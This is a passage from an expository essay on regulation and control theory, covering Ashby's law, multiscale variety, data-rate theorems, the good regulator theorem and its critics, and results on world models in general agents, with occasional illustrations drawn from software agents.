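Even when the total is correct, a system can have too few large-scale actions, as the uncoordinated ants do. Bar-Yam (2004), in *Multiscale variety in complex systems*, pointed out that Ashby's law doesn't account for a system's components and how they must act together, and proposed a version that does. In another of Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's examples, two people who cannot cooperate can each move many different objects alone, but they cannot move a couch.

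Suppose two rooms each need heat half the time, and each has a heater that is either on or off. To keep both rooms comfortable, each heater must be on when its own room needs heat and off when it doesn't. The variety of the pair is its entropy at scale 1 and the mutual information between its two members at scale 2.

| Pair | Scale 1 | Scale 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms that get cold independently | 2 bits | 0 bits |
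| Rooms that always get cold together | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Heaters that switch independently | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Heaters on a single switch | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam proved that a system can match its environment only if it has at least as much variety at every scale. Two heaters on a single switch have too little variety at scale 1 if the rooms get cold independently. If the rooms get cold together, heaters that switch independently have too little at scale 2, even though they would pass the single-scale test with 2 bits to the rooms' 1. Two thermostats with their own sensors avoid both problems, because they switch together exactly when the rooms cool together.

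In each line of the table, the two scales add up to 2 bits. This is an example of Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's sum rule, under which variety gained at a large scale is lost at a small one if the behaviour of each component taken separately stays the same. They apply the rule to an organisation of seven people, each with 3 bits of variety, or 21 bits in all. If everyone copies the leader, the organisation has 3 bits at each scale from one person up to seven. If all seven act independently, it has 21 bits at the smallest scale and none above it. Giving the lower ranks some freedom produces a distribution between these two.

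In *Special Operations Forces*, Norman and Bar-Yam (2016) find the same trade-off in the body. Muscle fibres have to contract together to move a limb, which leaves them little freedom to act separately. Immune cells act largely on their own and can attack a single bacterium, but they could not catch a ball. Norman and Bar-Yam argue that special forces should serve the world as a kind of immune system, with small units that make many of their own decisions. The theorem gives this limited support. It shows that a force without fine-grained variety must fail at tasks that require it, but not which tasks those are or whether the units would choose well. The analogy with the immune system provides no evidence on either question.

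The multiscale law matters for a fixed action set mainly because counting the possible actions can overstate what a system can do. Two people with ten movements each seem to have 100 joint actions, including both lifting a couch at the same time. If they cannot coordinate, they may do this by luck but cannot choose to do it when the couch needs moving. Similarly, a software agent that can rewrite any file, but only one at a time, has enormous variety but cannot safely make an update that requires two files to change at the same instant.

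## Does acting repeatedly or combining actions lift the limit?

Most regulators can act more than once. A bacterium keeps moving until it finds food, and a thermostat can switch its heater on and off all night. A regulator that picks one of c actions at each of T steps can choose among cᵀ sequences. Three actions over ten steps give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences, or about 15.8 bits, compared with 1.6 bits for a single step.

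The law already allows for repeated or combined actions, because what Ashby called a "move" can be a whole sequence. He compared it to chess, where the outcome depends on every move White and Black make. Each column of the outcome table then stands for a sequence, and the lower limit on the number of actions becomes a lower limit on the number of sequences. The regulator that needed 600 actions to meet 600 disturbances in a single step might need only three if it had six steps, because three actions can form 3⁶ = 729 sequences. Five steps would be too few, because they allow only 3⁵ = 243 sequences.

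The extra sequences help more when they lead to more distinct outcomes. On a keypad with three buttons, each of the 59,049 ten-press sequences is a different code. A lift that can only go up one floor, go down one floor or stay put has just as many ten-step sequences, but they end at only 21 different floors because ups cancel downs.

Using several actions at once has similar effects. Two actions may achieve together what neither does alone, as when someone turns a key and pushes a door. But if the drill shop's program could send any combination of its six replies, it would have 2⁶ = 64 responses, and none would help the customer with the smoking battery. A software agent with a few simple tools can do a great deal if it can call them repeatedly, so limiting its number of steps also restricts what it can do, just as limiting its tools does.

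The possible sequences of disturbances also multiply over time. Ashby imagined a water bath that meets one of three disturbances at a time: a cold draught, sunshine or a cold object. If 400 of them arrive in a year, there are 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences. If each disturbance needs its own response, the regulator needs 3⁴⁰⁰ sequences of responses. Three actions provide exactly that many, but two provide only 2⁴⁰⁰, and the shortage grows with every disturbance. Repetition therefore makes up for missing actions only if the regulator can act several times for each disturbance.

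### Regulation by error

A thermostat for a water bath reacts to a cold flask only once the water begins to cool, so its information about the disturbance comes from the error that the disturbance has already caused. Ashby called such a regulator "error-controlled", and engineers call the loop from outcome back to action "feedback". Similarly, a long shortage of oxygen at high altitude eventually leads the human body to make more red blood cells.

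In a cool room, turning the heater on and off is enough to control the bath's temperature. The flask, a draught and an open door all cool the water, so heating counters all three and the thermostat need not tell them apart. The thermostat can also produce intermediate amounts of heat by alternating between on and off. A heater that switches at most once a minute can run for any whole number of minutes from zero to ten in a ten-minute period, which gives eleven amounts of heat. This works only if the heater can warm the water faster than the worst disturbance cools it, and if the water cools by itself when the heater is off. If the room is hotter than the bath should be, no sequence of heating and waiting will keep the bath at the right temperature.

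The selector in an old telephone exchange needed only two actions. In Ashby's description, it tried the lines in order, moved on if a line was engaged, and stopped at the first free one. Ten lines have 1,024 possible patterns of engaged and free, and with these two actions the selector can find a free line in every pattern except the one in which all the lines are engaged. This takes time, since the selector may have to try all ten lines.

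A good policy can reduce the time needed. One of Ashby's exercises asks how long it takes to find a particular card in a shuffled pack of 52. On average, someone who turns the cards over one by one needs 26.5 looks, compared with 52 for someone who puts each wrong card back and reshuffles.

Regulation by error, in which the action depends only on the outcome, has a limit that regulation by foresight does not. If no column of the outcome table contains repeats, regulation by error cannot reduce the variety of outcomes at all. If two disturbances led to the same outcome, the regulator would take the same action against both, and that outcome would appear twice in the action's column. Every disturbance must therefore produce a different outcome. Ashby stated this result and added a more intuitive reason for it. The regulator gets information about disturbances only through their effect on the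 outcome, so the more constant it keeps the outcome, the less information it receives.

A thermostat can control a bath by reacting to errors because temperature varies continuously and small errors do no harm. If the water cools slightly, the thermostat starts heating before the drop becomes serious. Ashby gave the example of a land animal, which passes through many degrees of thirst before it dies and can turn back towards water at any of them. Error control works well when the first detectable error is much smaller than the first unacceptable one.

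### When errors grow

An error in a water bath gets worse slowly. A broom balanced upright on a hand is harder to manage, because the further it leans, the faster it falls. A simple model of such a system is

x′ = a·x + u.

Here x is the current deviation from the target, x′ is the deviation one step later, and u is the action. If the regulator does nothing, the deviation grows by a factor of a in each step. Suppose x must always stay between −1 and 1, and the regulator can see x exactly.

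If a = 2, two actions are enough to keep x between −1 and 1. The regulator subtracts 1 when x is positive and adds 1 otherwise. A deviation of 0.8 becomes 1.6 − 1 = 0.6, and then 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. Doubling any value between 0 and 1 gives a value between 0 and 2, and subtracting 1 brings it back to between −1 and 1. The negative half works the same way.

If a = 3, two actions cannot be enough, whatever their sizes. An action shifts all deviations by the same amount, so it does not bring them closer together. An interval of starting points of length L therefore has length 3L after one step, and it fits into the acceptable range, which has length 2, only if L is at most 2/3. Two actions can thus handle starting points with a total length of at most 4/3, which is less than the full range. Three actions can handle all of it: subtracting 2 from the tripled deviation if it started above 1/3, adding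 2 if it started below −1/3, and adding nothing otherwise.

The regulator with two actions can't overcome the limit by using longer sequences. Over ten steps it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences, but each works for at most 1/59,049 of the starting range, because errors grow by a factor of 3¹⁰ = 59,049. At most about 1.7% of the starting points can therefore stay in range for all ten steps, and the share shrinks with each further step. Three actions give 59,049 sequences over ten steps, exactly the number required. The number of available sequences and the number required both grow exponentially, so the regulator can keep the whole starting range under control only if the number available grows at least as fast as the number required.

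This comparison assumes that nothing unexpected happens. Suppose that an unpredictable push of up to d in either direction also arrives at every step. A stretch of length L then spreads to length aL + 2d, which must not exceed 2. Each action can therefore cover a length of at most 2(1 − d)/a, and the regulator needs at least

a/(1 − d)

actions. Rungger and Zamani (2017), in *Invariance Feedback Entropy of Uncertain Control Systems*, proved a more general version for systems with several dimensions. In one dimension their bound on the information rate is the base-2 logarithm of this expression.

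| Growth factor a | Largest push d | Actions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | no finite number |

The fourth line is a rescaled version of one of Rungger and Zamani's examples. Deviations there halve by themselves at every step, but the pushes are so large that the regulator still needs two actions. In the last line, a push can use up the entire acceptable range, so the regulator has to cancel each deviation exactly before the push arrives. That requires a different action for every possible deviation, which is a very large number of actions. If the acceptable range is a tenth wider at each end, eleven are enough.

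### The data-rate theorem

Control engineers arrived at the same limit by asking how much information a sensor must send to a controller. Their answer, the data-rate theorem, covers systems in which several quantities change together. Each such system has characteristic growth factors, called eigenvalues and written λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and those larger than 1 in absolute value are unstable. *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026) gives the standard condition for stabilising a linear system, where R is the number of bits per step:

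R > the sum of log₂|λᵢ| over all unstable eigenvalues.

If a system has growth factors of 2, 3 and 0.5, only the first two count, so the controller needs more than log₂ 2 + log₂ 3 ≈ 2.6 bits per step. A choice among c actions carries at most log₂ c bits, so a controller with fewer than six actions will fail. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits general versions of the theorem to Tatikonda and Mitter, among others, and versions for noisy systems to Nair and Evans, among others.

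The condition concerns only whether the system stays stable. According to *LQG Control with Minimum Directed Information* (2015), the minimum rate needed for mean-square stability does not depend on the noise, but the rate needed for a given level of performance does. Mean-square stability requires only that the average squared deviation stay finite, so a stable system may still stray further than its users can accept.

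A limited data rate is also a milder restriction than a fixed action set. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, studied the one-dimensional system with random noise that may occasionally be very large. They proved that the controller needs exactly ⌊a⌋ + 1 different messages per step to stabilize it, where ⌊a⌋ is the growth factor a rounded down. When a is at least 1 but less than 2, the controller needs two messages, or one bit, per step.

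Their controller usually assumes that the deviation is within some bound, and the bit gives only the deviation's sign. From time to time, the bit instead indicates whether the bound still holds. If it doesn't, the controller stops acting and tests larger and larger bounds until it has located the deviation, then resumes with larger corrections. The same bit can therefore lead to a correction of 1 at one time and 1,000 at another. The controller has an unlimited range of actions, even though it receives only one of two messages at each step.

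A regulator with a fixed set of actions cannot do this. In the example with a = 2 and corrections of 1, suppose an unusual push takes the deviation to 1.1. The regulator subtracts 1 at every step, but the deviation still grows to 1.2, 1.4, 1.8 and then 2.6. The action is the right kind but is no longer strong enough. Kostina and colleagues credit Nair and Evans with the corresponding result for sensors: if the noise has no upper limit and the scheme for reporting the deviation is fixed, a shock eventually hits the system from which it cannot recover, however many bits the scheme uses.

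An average data rate can also understate the number of actions that a regulator needs. In another of Rungger and Zamani's examples, the system is unpredictable only at every other step, so half a bit per step is enough on average. The regulator still needs two actions, because it has to choose between them at each unpredictable step.

For nonlinear systems, Nair, Evans, Mareels and Moran introduced topological feedback entropy, which *Two Extensions of Topological Feedback Entropy* (2012) describes as the rate at which a system generates information that a controller must deal with to keep it in a given set. A closely related quantity, invariance entropy, is based on the smallest collection of T-step action sequences that includes a successful one for every starting point. It measures how fast that collection grows with T. In the example with a = 3, the collection grows as 3ᵀ, so the invariance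 entropy is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits per step. The two quantities agree under the conditions in *Network entropy and data rates required for networked control* (2014), which include being able to move from any point in the set to its interior in one step.

Other things besides instability can make this number large. *Invariance Entropy in the Dust* (Yao, 2026) constructs a system whose starting state contains an endless list of binary instructions. To stay exactly inside the acceptable set, the controls must follow every instruction, so the number of sequences needed doubles with each unit of time, a rate of one bit per unit. But the effect of a mistake shrinks exponentially the later it occurs. If the system may stray from the set by some small fixed distance, only the first few instructions matter, so a fixed number of sequences is enough for ever and the long-run rate is zero. A designer who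 requires exactness where a small error would be harmless may therefore wrongly conclude that a short list of actions cannot work.

### What a bit of information is worth

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), put a limit on what any controller can gain from observation. They compared closed-loop control, in which the action depends on what the controller observes, with open-loop control, in which it does not. Let ΔH be the amount by which control reduces the entropy of the system, and let I be the mutual information between the system's initial state and the controller. Then

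ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I,

where ΔH(open) is the greatest reduction that the controller could achieve without observing anything. Each bit that it gathers can lower the system's entropy by at most one further bit.

The reason is that observation only narrows down the possibilities. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2004) treats a closed-loop controller as a collection of open-loop controllers, each acting on the possibilities that remain after a particular observation. The observation removes I bits of uncertainty on average, and the chosen action can then remove no more than a blind action could remove from the same possibilities.

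Their example has two actions. Suppose a coin lies under a cup, equally likely to show heads or tails, and a player can either turn it over or leave it alone. Without looking, the player cannot reduce the uncertainty about which side is up. Looking provides one bit of information, which lets the player make sure the coin shows heads. A third action, replacing the coin with one glued heads up, would remove the whole bit of uncertainty without the player having to look. Touchette and Lloyd call such actions "many-to-one" because they take several initial states to the same final state. In an outcome table, these actions are the columns with repeated outcomes.

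The bound also explains why two actions fail when a = 3. Every available action triples the spread of deviations, which adds about 1.6 bits of uncertainty. The controller has to gather and use at least that much information per step to keep the uncertainty from growing, and a choice between two actions can use only one bit. Touchette and Lloyd warn, however, that limiting entropy is necessary for control but not sufficient. The room that is always at 5 degrees has no uncertainty in its temperature, but the temperature is still wrong.

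Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, addressed the question for continuous operation. When a controller that has been holding a system steady is switched off, the system starts to drift and its entropy begins to rise. They call the rate of that rise at the moment of switching off the passive entropy rate. They proved that information must flow from the system to the control actions at least this fast.

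The result applies to noisy and nonlinear systems, and it gives the information needed for each level of performance as well as for bare stability. It can also give a useful bound for a system that is already stable, for which the data-rate theorem requires no information at all. In one of their examples, a bit of computer memory flips at random, at a rate of γ flips per unit of time in either direction, and a controller tries to keep it at 0. If the bit is to be at 0 for a fraction p of the time, the controller needs information at a rate of at least

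(2p − 1) · γ · log₂(p/(1 − p)).

With one flip an hour on average, this comes to about 0.5 bits an hour for p = 0.7, 2.5 bits for p = 0.9 and 6.5 bits for p = 0.99. The rate grows without limit as p approaches 1. The controller always has the same two actions, flipping the bit or leaving it alone, and each choice between them can use at most one bit of information. Higher reliability therefore requires more frequent choices.

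Leighton and colleagues also found that the controller which uses the least information sometimes flips the bit from right to wrong. For p = 0.7, it does so at about 0.43 times the natural flip rate while the bit is at 0. This protocol is best when only the information used and the share of time spent in the right state matter, but it would be dangerous if a single wrong flip could launch a missile.

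### When the first error is final

In most of these results, the system can recover after straying. Kostina and colleagues' controller does nothing while it searches for a deviation that has escaped its bounds, and the deviation grows in the meantime. Leighton and colleagues assume that the system is in a steady state, straying and returning indefinitely, and that its drift without control depends only on its present state. They leave control over a limited time to future work. Neither analysis measures the chance that a system will ever enter a state from which it cannot return.

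Ashby saw that success over a long period needs its own definition. Someone who buys three lottery tickets and wins on one has done well overall, but someone who is tried three times for murder and acquitted once has not. Where each disturbance threatens death, he wrote, the whole sequence is good only if every outcome is good. A regulator that meets 400 such disturbances, and independently has a 99% chance of surviving each, has a 1.8% chance of surviving them all. If its chance of surviving each is 99.9%, its chance of surviving them all is still only 67%.

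An irreversible harm also reduces the number of useful sequences that a small action set can produce. In the formula cᵀ, T can count only the steps before the harm becomes final. If there is one such step, the regulator has only c responses, and the single-round test of coverage applies again. The drill shop's program may be able to send twenty messages in a row, but the last nineteen can't prevent a fire if the battery ignites after the first.

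Trial and error is even less suitable when the trials do damage. The telephone selector could safely test an engaged line because the test left the line unchanged. If an assistant deletes the wrong file or removes the wrong customer from a waiting list, and has no action to undo the change, it can detect the error but not correct it.

Error control is weakest here because the regulator receives no information until something has started to go wrong, so it needs an earlier signal. In Ashby's example, a mouse that reacts to the cat's approach can reach its hole before the claws strike. This mouse needs no more actions than one that waits to feel the claws, but it has time to use them.

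## Does a good controller have to contain a model of its world?

A mouse that runs from an approaching cat is responding to an attack that has not happened yet. It must somehow connect the sight of the cat with its claws, so one might say that the mouse carries a model of the cat in its head. Conant and Ashby (1970) tried to turn this idea into a proof in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. Roger Conant was an information engineer and Ashby's colleague at the University of Illinois. Later writers call their result the good regulator theorem.

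Conant and Ashby's "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System" proves a much weaker result than its title states. If the title were literally true, cutting an AI system's list of actions would do little to simplify the system, because a program with three replies would still have to model every customer, drill and parcel it might deal with. Some later theorems come closer to the title, but the ones that require a detailed model apply to regulators with many different tasks.

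Conant and Ashby were writing partly for engineers. An engineer designing a regulator for the traffic around an airport usually begins by modelling the traffic, and may worry that this is a waste of time. Conant and Ashby were also writing for neurologists, who could suggest that the brain models its surroundings but could not show that it has to.

Conant and Ashby preferred regulators that act on causes to regulators that act on errors. A cow's brain has a centre that makes the muscles and liver produce more heat when the blood cools. But if ice-cold air blows past the cow, the temperature in its brain rises without falling first, because the skin has already sensed the cold. Conant and Ashby called error control "primitive and demonstrably inferior", and from then on mainly considered regulators that respond to the cause.

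### The theorem and its proof

Let S be the state of the system, R the regulator's action and Z the outcome. The state serves as the disturbance in an outcome table, so the state and the action together determine the outcome. Each state has a fixed probability. A regulator is a set of probabilities p(R|S), one for each action in each state.

Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes H(Z), the entropy of the outcomes, as small as possible. They considered other standards of success, including the obvious one, that the outcome should fall in a set of good outcomes. They liked entropy because it also works for outcomes that have names but no numerical values, such as the species of fish in a trawler's net.

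According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator acts as a function of the system's state, so it takes the same action every time a given state occurs. In symbols, R = h(S), where h maps states to actions.

Most of the proof is a lemma: if an optimal regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state, both actions must lead to the same outcome. Ashby's butler shows why. Mr. A and Mr. C accept only sherry, and Mrs. B accepts only gin. Suppose the three guests are equally likely to come, and the butler serves Mrs. B and Mr. C correctly but tosses a coin between sherry and gin for Mr. A. A guest is then displeased with probability 1/6, which gives an entropy of 0.65 bits. If the butler gives Mr. A sherry three times out of four, the probability falls to 1/12 and the entropy to 0.41 bits. If he always gives Mr. A sherry, both fall to zero.

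The same argument works in general. Suppose a regulator chooses randomly between two actions in some state, and they lead to different outcomes. Shifting a little probability towards the action with the more likely outcome makes the two outcomes' probabilities more unequal, which always lowers the entropy. (If the outcomes are equally likely, a shift in either direction lowers it.) The original regulator therefore wasn't optimal.

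The rest of the proof removes randomness from the regulator's choices. An optimal regulator may still choose randomly between actions that lead to the same outcome, as a butler might toss a coin to choose between two bottles of sherry. Conant and Ashby consider this needlessly complex. In each state, they give one of these actions a probability of 1 and the others 0. The outcomes don't change, so the regulator is still optimal, and its actions are now a function of the state.

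Conant and Ashby called such a regulator a model of the system because the mapping h determines its actions from the system's states. From this they concluded that there was no longer any question "whether the brain models its environment: it must".

### Where the title goes beyond the proof

The word "every" in Conant and Ashby's title is too strong. The mathematician John Baez pointed out in 2016 that the paper does not establish its headline claim. John Wentworth made the same point in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), and thought the title and summary might be the most misleading he had seen on a mathematics paper. A butler who tosses a coin to choose between two equally suitable sherries does as well as one who doesn't, but the theorem does not show that he is a model of anything. Conant and Ashby acknowledged this but dismissed such regulators as unnecessarily complex. Thobani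 doubts that they are in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, because building a device with no randomness can take more work than building one with some.

The word "model" is a bigger problem, because any function of the system's state counts as one, even a function that sends every state to the same action. In one of Thobani's examples, a golfer putts on ground that slopes so that the ball always ends up in the hole. The simplest good regulator holds the putter at an arbitrary angle, say 63 degrees, wherever the hole is. That angle counts as a model of the hole's position, though nobody could learn anything about the hole from it. At the other extreme, Wentworth describes a regulator that copies its input to its output. It also counts as a model, however complex the system, though it computes nothing from that input.

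Conant and Ashby knew that the word "model" was hard to pin down. They discussed a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, a relief map of Switzerland with exaggerated mountains, and a subway map that shows only the connections, and found no natural boundary between models and other things. They remarked that adjusting the definitions could make almost any claim true, including their own title. They thought their definition identified a case worth stating, but it is very loose.

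The word "good" is also misleading, because a regulator can keep entropy low while producing a bad outcome, as with the room that is always at 5 degrees. The butler can reach zero entropy by serving whisky to everyone. That makes him an optimal regulator, and he also counts as a model of the guest, because his choice is a constant function of the guest.

Sometimes a regulator can reliably produce only the bad outcome. Suppose a city's streets fill with rubbish unless crews sweep them, and on one day in four a storm undoes the sweeping. Sweeping every day gives clean streets three days out of four and an outcome entropy of about 0.8 bits, while never sweeping gives filthy streets every day and an entropy of zero. By Conant and Ashby's standard, the city is therefore a good regulator only if it never sweeps.

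One can reply that "good" here means only good at keeping things regular, as the paper openly states. Thobani reports a reviewer's similar suggestion that Conant and Ashby may have thought the hard part was confining the outcome to a narrow range, and that the position of the range was a matter of choice. This fairly describes a thermostat with a dial, but not the city, which can have regular streets only if it accepts filthy ones.

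Finally, the proof assumes that the regulator sees the system's state perfectly, since it lets the action depend on S in any way. Wentworth objects that the paper first describes a regulator with its own source of information and then proves something about a regulator that reads the state directly. A household thermostat, for example, reads only the room's temperature, not the weather. One can make it fit the proof's assumption by dividing time into short steps and treating the temperature at the start of each step as the state. The theorem then implies only the obvious conclusion that the heater's setting depends on the temperature.

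Wentworth partly repairs this. Suppose the regulator receives an observation X that is enough to work out the state, and maximises a numerical score for outcomes instead of minimising entropy, which also deals with the filthy streets. Then the simplest optimal regulator acts exactly as if it had worked out the state and forgotten everything else. If X leaves the state uncertain, the regulator acts as if it had calculated the probability of each state given X (the posterior distribution) and used only that. Two observations with the same posterior pose the same decision problem, so the regulator doesn't need to respond to them differently. However, this result only describes how the regulator behaves, and a lookup table from observations to actions could behave the same way without representing the state anywhere.

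### The internal model principle

In the 1970s, control engineers developed a stricter result related to the theorem, the internal model principle. *The Internal Model Principle*, an online explanation, gives the usual summary, that a feedback regulator has to include a dynamic model of its environment, but warns that every word of it needs qualification. For example, when a ship's stabiliser cancels a regular swell perfectly, the ship does not roll, so the stabiliser has no error to react to. Its fins still have to keep moving, so the stabiliser must generate the rhythm itself.

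Thobani sets out a general version by the control theorist W. M. Wonham. Wonham assumes that regulation eventually becomes perfect, and that the controller runs by its own rule whenever there is no error. He also assumes that the state of the surroundings determines the controller's state, and that an observer could work out the surroundings' initial state from the controller's full sequence of states. Different states of the surroundings must then go with different states of the controller. If the surroundings keep changing, this rules out a controller that never changes, like the golfer's fixed putter.

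Thobani argues that even this definition of a model is too permissive. A bicycle's suspension spring has a different length for each height of the ground, so on suitable terrain it meets Wonham's conditions. But it gets all its information from the ground at that moment, and no one could use it to predict the height of the ground ahead.

A rock on a beach can also meet the definition. Suppose high and low waves alternate, and the first wave throws the rock up the beach if it is high or drags it to the seabed if it is low. Suppose also that the rock gives off radiation in a pattern that never repeats, which acts as a kind of clock. The rock's position records the first wave and its clock records the time, which together determine the height of the current wave. The rock's states therefore fall into two separate groups, one for high waves and one for low waves, so the rock satisfies the definition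 of an internal model of the sea.

Thobani concludes that mappings between systems are too easy to find for a mapping alone to make one system a model of the other. For something to be a genuine model, an agent must use its variables to predict variables in the world. The rock and the bicycle show that these theorems don't establish whether a controller can foresee or plan, although people in psychology, neuroscience and robotics have cited them for that purpose. Neither example refutes the mathematics, since the rock regulates nothing and the bicycle counts as perfectly regulated only once the ground is level.

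### When a regulator has to remember for later

Wentworth's main repair adds a reason to keep information. The regulator receives an observation X, stores something about it in a memory M, and only later receives a second piece of information, Y, which determines the task. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* gives four conditions under which the memory has to be a model:

- The regulator makes the best possible decisions, judged by the expected score.
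- Information arrives at different times, and the regulator has to keep some of it until it decides.
- Storage is costly, so the memory holds as little as possible.
- The later tasks are varied enough that, for any two different posteriors, at least one task has a different best action under each.

Under these conditions, the memory must contain exactly the posterior distribution of the state, though it may encode it in any way.

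For example, a weather adviser reads her instruments in the morning and writes a short note. In the afternoon, people phone to ask whether to go ahead with their plans, and she answers "go" or "cancel" from the note alone. If the only caller is a man who cancels his walk when the chance of rain is above 40%, the note only needs to show whether it is above 40%. A bride with an outdoor wedding might cancel at 15%, and a farmer might keep mowing until 70%. If a caller's threshold could be anything, the note has to give the probability itself.

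The proof works in the same way. If two mornings have the same chance of rain, every caller should get the same answer on both, so the shortest note is the same for both. If the chances differ, some caller has a threshold between them and should get a different answer on each morning, so the notes must differ. Each possible note therefore stands for exactly one probability.

This is a model in a much fuller sense than a putter held at 63 degrees. The adviser needs it, even though she has only two answers, because of the variety of her callers. The conditions are demanding, however. Real regulators are seldom optimal, and one with plenty of memory might keep the raw instrument readings and calculate a probability only when somebody phoned.

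### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) defend the claim that every good regulator has a model by changing what it means to have one. Their agent's actions depend on its internal state, which changes when its sensors receive something. An observer chooses which combinations of agent and environment states are good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty collection of good combinations that the agent and its environment never leave once they start in it.

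The observer can use this collection to assign a "belief" to each of the agent's internal states. The belief is the set of all environment states that accompany that internal state in the collection. Suppose a working thermostat heats only when the room is between 19 and 21 degrees and idles only when the room is between 20 and 22. An observer can then interpret "heating" as the belief that the room is between 19 and 21 degrees.

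The agent's beliefs change in a reasonable way. Suppose the environment is in one of the states that the agent "believes" possible. After the next action and sensor reading, the combination of agent and environment is still in the collection, because no combination in it leads outside. The agent's new belief therefore still allows the environment's true state, even if the agent has forgotten some details. Because every combination in the collection is good, the agent also always "believes" that its goal is satisfied. Virgo and colleagues prove the converse too, so an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it this way.

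The theorem needs few assumptions beyond the definition of regulation, although it covers only deterministic systems that move in discrete steps. It is this general because it allows trivial beliefs. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its belief is always that the door is somewhere in the range where the doorstop works. Under the theorem, the doorstop has a model, as does a detective whose beliefs change with each clue. Virgo and colleagues accept this, and add that the model belongs as much to the observer as to the agent.

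They also reject the practical advice in the 1970 paper. Conant and Ashby thought their theorem showed that a designer must build a model, either deliberately or by improving the regulator until it contained one. Someone designing a doorstop does not need to build a model. The theorem of Virgo and colleagues does not show how much a particular regulator has to store, which the designer of a narrow system needs to know.

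### Agents with many goals

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise without any internal representation of it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea mathematically for agents that can pursue many goals. It defines a world model as an estimate of the probability P that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, for every a, s and s′.

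Their agent observes its environment fully. The environment has finitely many states, the probabilities of moving between them don't change, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent receives goals made up of sub-goals in sequence, such as reaching one place and then another, and a goal may offer a choice between sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For each goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

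Richens and colleagues proved that anyone who can watch such an agent choose can recover its world model. Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens with probability 0.7, and an experimenter wants to infer this number from the robot's behaviour. The experimenter sets the robot a goal for 100 pushes. Before it starts, the robot must predict that the door will open either at most r times or more than r times, and it meets the goal if the prediction is right. A capable robot chooses "more than r" when r is 20 and "at most r" when r is 90. As the experimenter raises r from zero, an optimal robot switches its choice at 70, which reveals that the probability is about 0.7.

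A robot that makes mistakes switches less precisely, so the estimate is rougher. The error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.7 and a failure rate of 10%, this is about 0.07 at depth 101 and about 0.02 at depth 1,001. Even with a failure rate of 90%, it is only about 0.06 at depth 1,001. So an agent that does at least this well on all long tasks must know a good deal about its world, even if it often fails at them.

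The guarantee is weak for rare events. If an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of some result, the bound at depth 1,001 with a 10% failure rate is about 0.0015, which is larger than the probability. An agent can therefore meet the standard without having learned that the result ever happens, which is a serious gap for a designer worried about smoking batteries.

In an experiment with a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. They still recovered the transition probabilities from these agents with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

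By contrast, Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be optimal for every one-step goal, meaning one it must reach immediately after its first action, without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. They did this by constructing an agent that is optimal whatever the value of the probability in question. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. For example, a robot that only has to choose between pushing and pulling a door just needs to know that pushing works better.

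Richens and colleagues give the 1970 theorem little weight because they don't regard a policy without randomness, which may be constant, as meaningful evidence that an agent has a model. That objection doesn't apply to their own theorem, because the recovered model predicts what the environment will do. But their theorem doesn't fully meet Thobani's requirement that the agent use the model. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, it shows only that the information is present in the policy, not that the agent plans with it.

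### What an agent has to remember

The robot at the sticky door operates in one environment and observes all of it. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that may be in any of several environments without being told which. Suppose two environments look identical at some point but require different actions there. If an agent does nearly as well as possible in both, its memory must on average differ between them when it reaches that point. Otherwise it would choose in the same way in both environments and go wrong in at least one.

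They tested this in a small maze called ForkWorld. A corridor leads to a fork, and the agent's goal is the end of either the upper or the lower arm. In half the cases, the controls for up and down are swapped. Nothing in the corridor reveals whether they are swapped, so the agent has to try an arm, see which way it moves, and turn back if necessary. Each figure is an average over eight training runs.

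| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 19% |
| Remembers the last few steps | 88% |
| Learned memory of states | 75% |
| Learned memory of states and actions | 78% |
| No memory, but told whether the controls are swapped | 100% |

An agent without memory could reach 50% by always pressing the same button at the fork. The trained agent did worse because it often ran out of time there without choosing a path, so its 19% reflects poor training as well as missing information. Poor training also limited the agents with learned memory. One that was told about the controls still reached only 78%.

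Yamin and colleagues then tried to tell from the agents' internal states whether the controls were swapped. On the first visit to the fork, their predictions were no better than guessing for any agent. After the agents had tried an arm and come back, the predictions were right 50% of the time for the agent without memory and 97% to 100% of the time for those with memory, which had stored the information they needed.

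They needed to store it because it changed the right action. Yamin and colleagues call two environments control-equivalent if the same actions are nearly optimal in both, for every goal and in every state. An agent can treat such environments as one, even if they behave differently in other ways. It also doesn't need separate memories for environments that are not equivalent if some action works well enough in both. Yamin and colleagues can recover the environment's local dynamics from an agent's memory only if they also assume that the memory is good enough to predict how well the agent would do on a range of extra goals that test single steps.

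### How much a narrow system needs to tell apart

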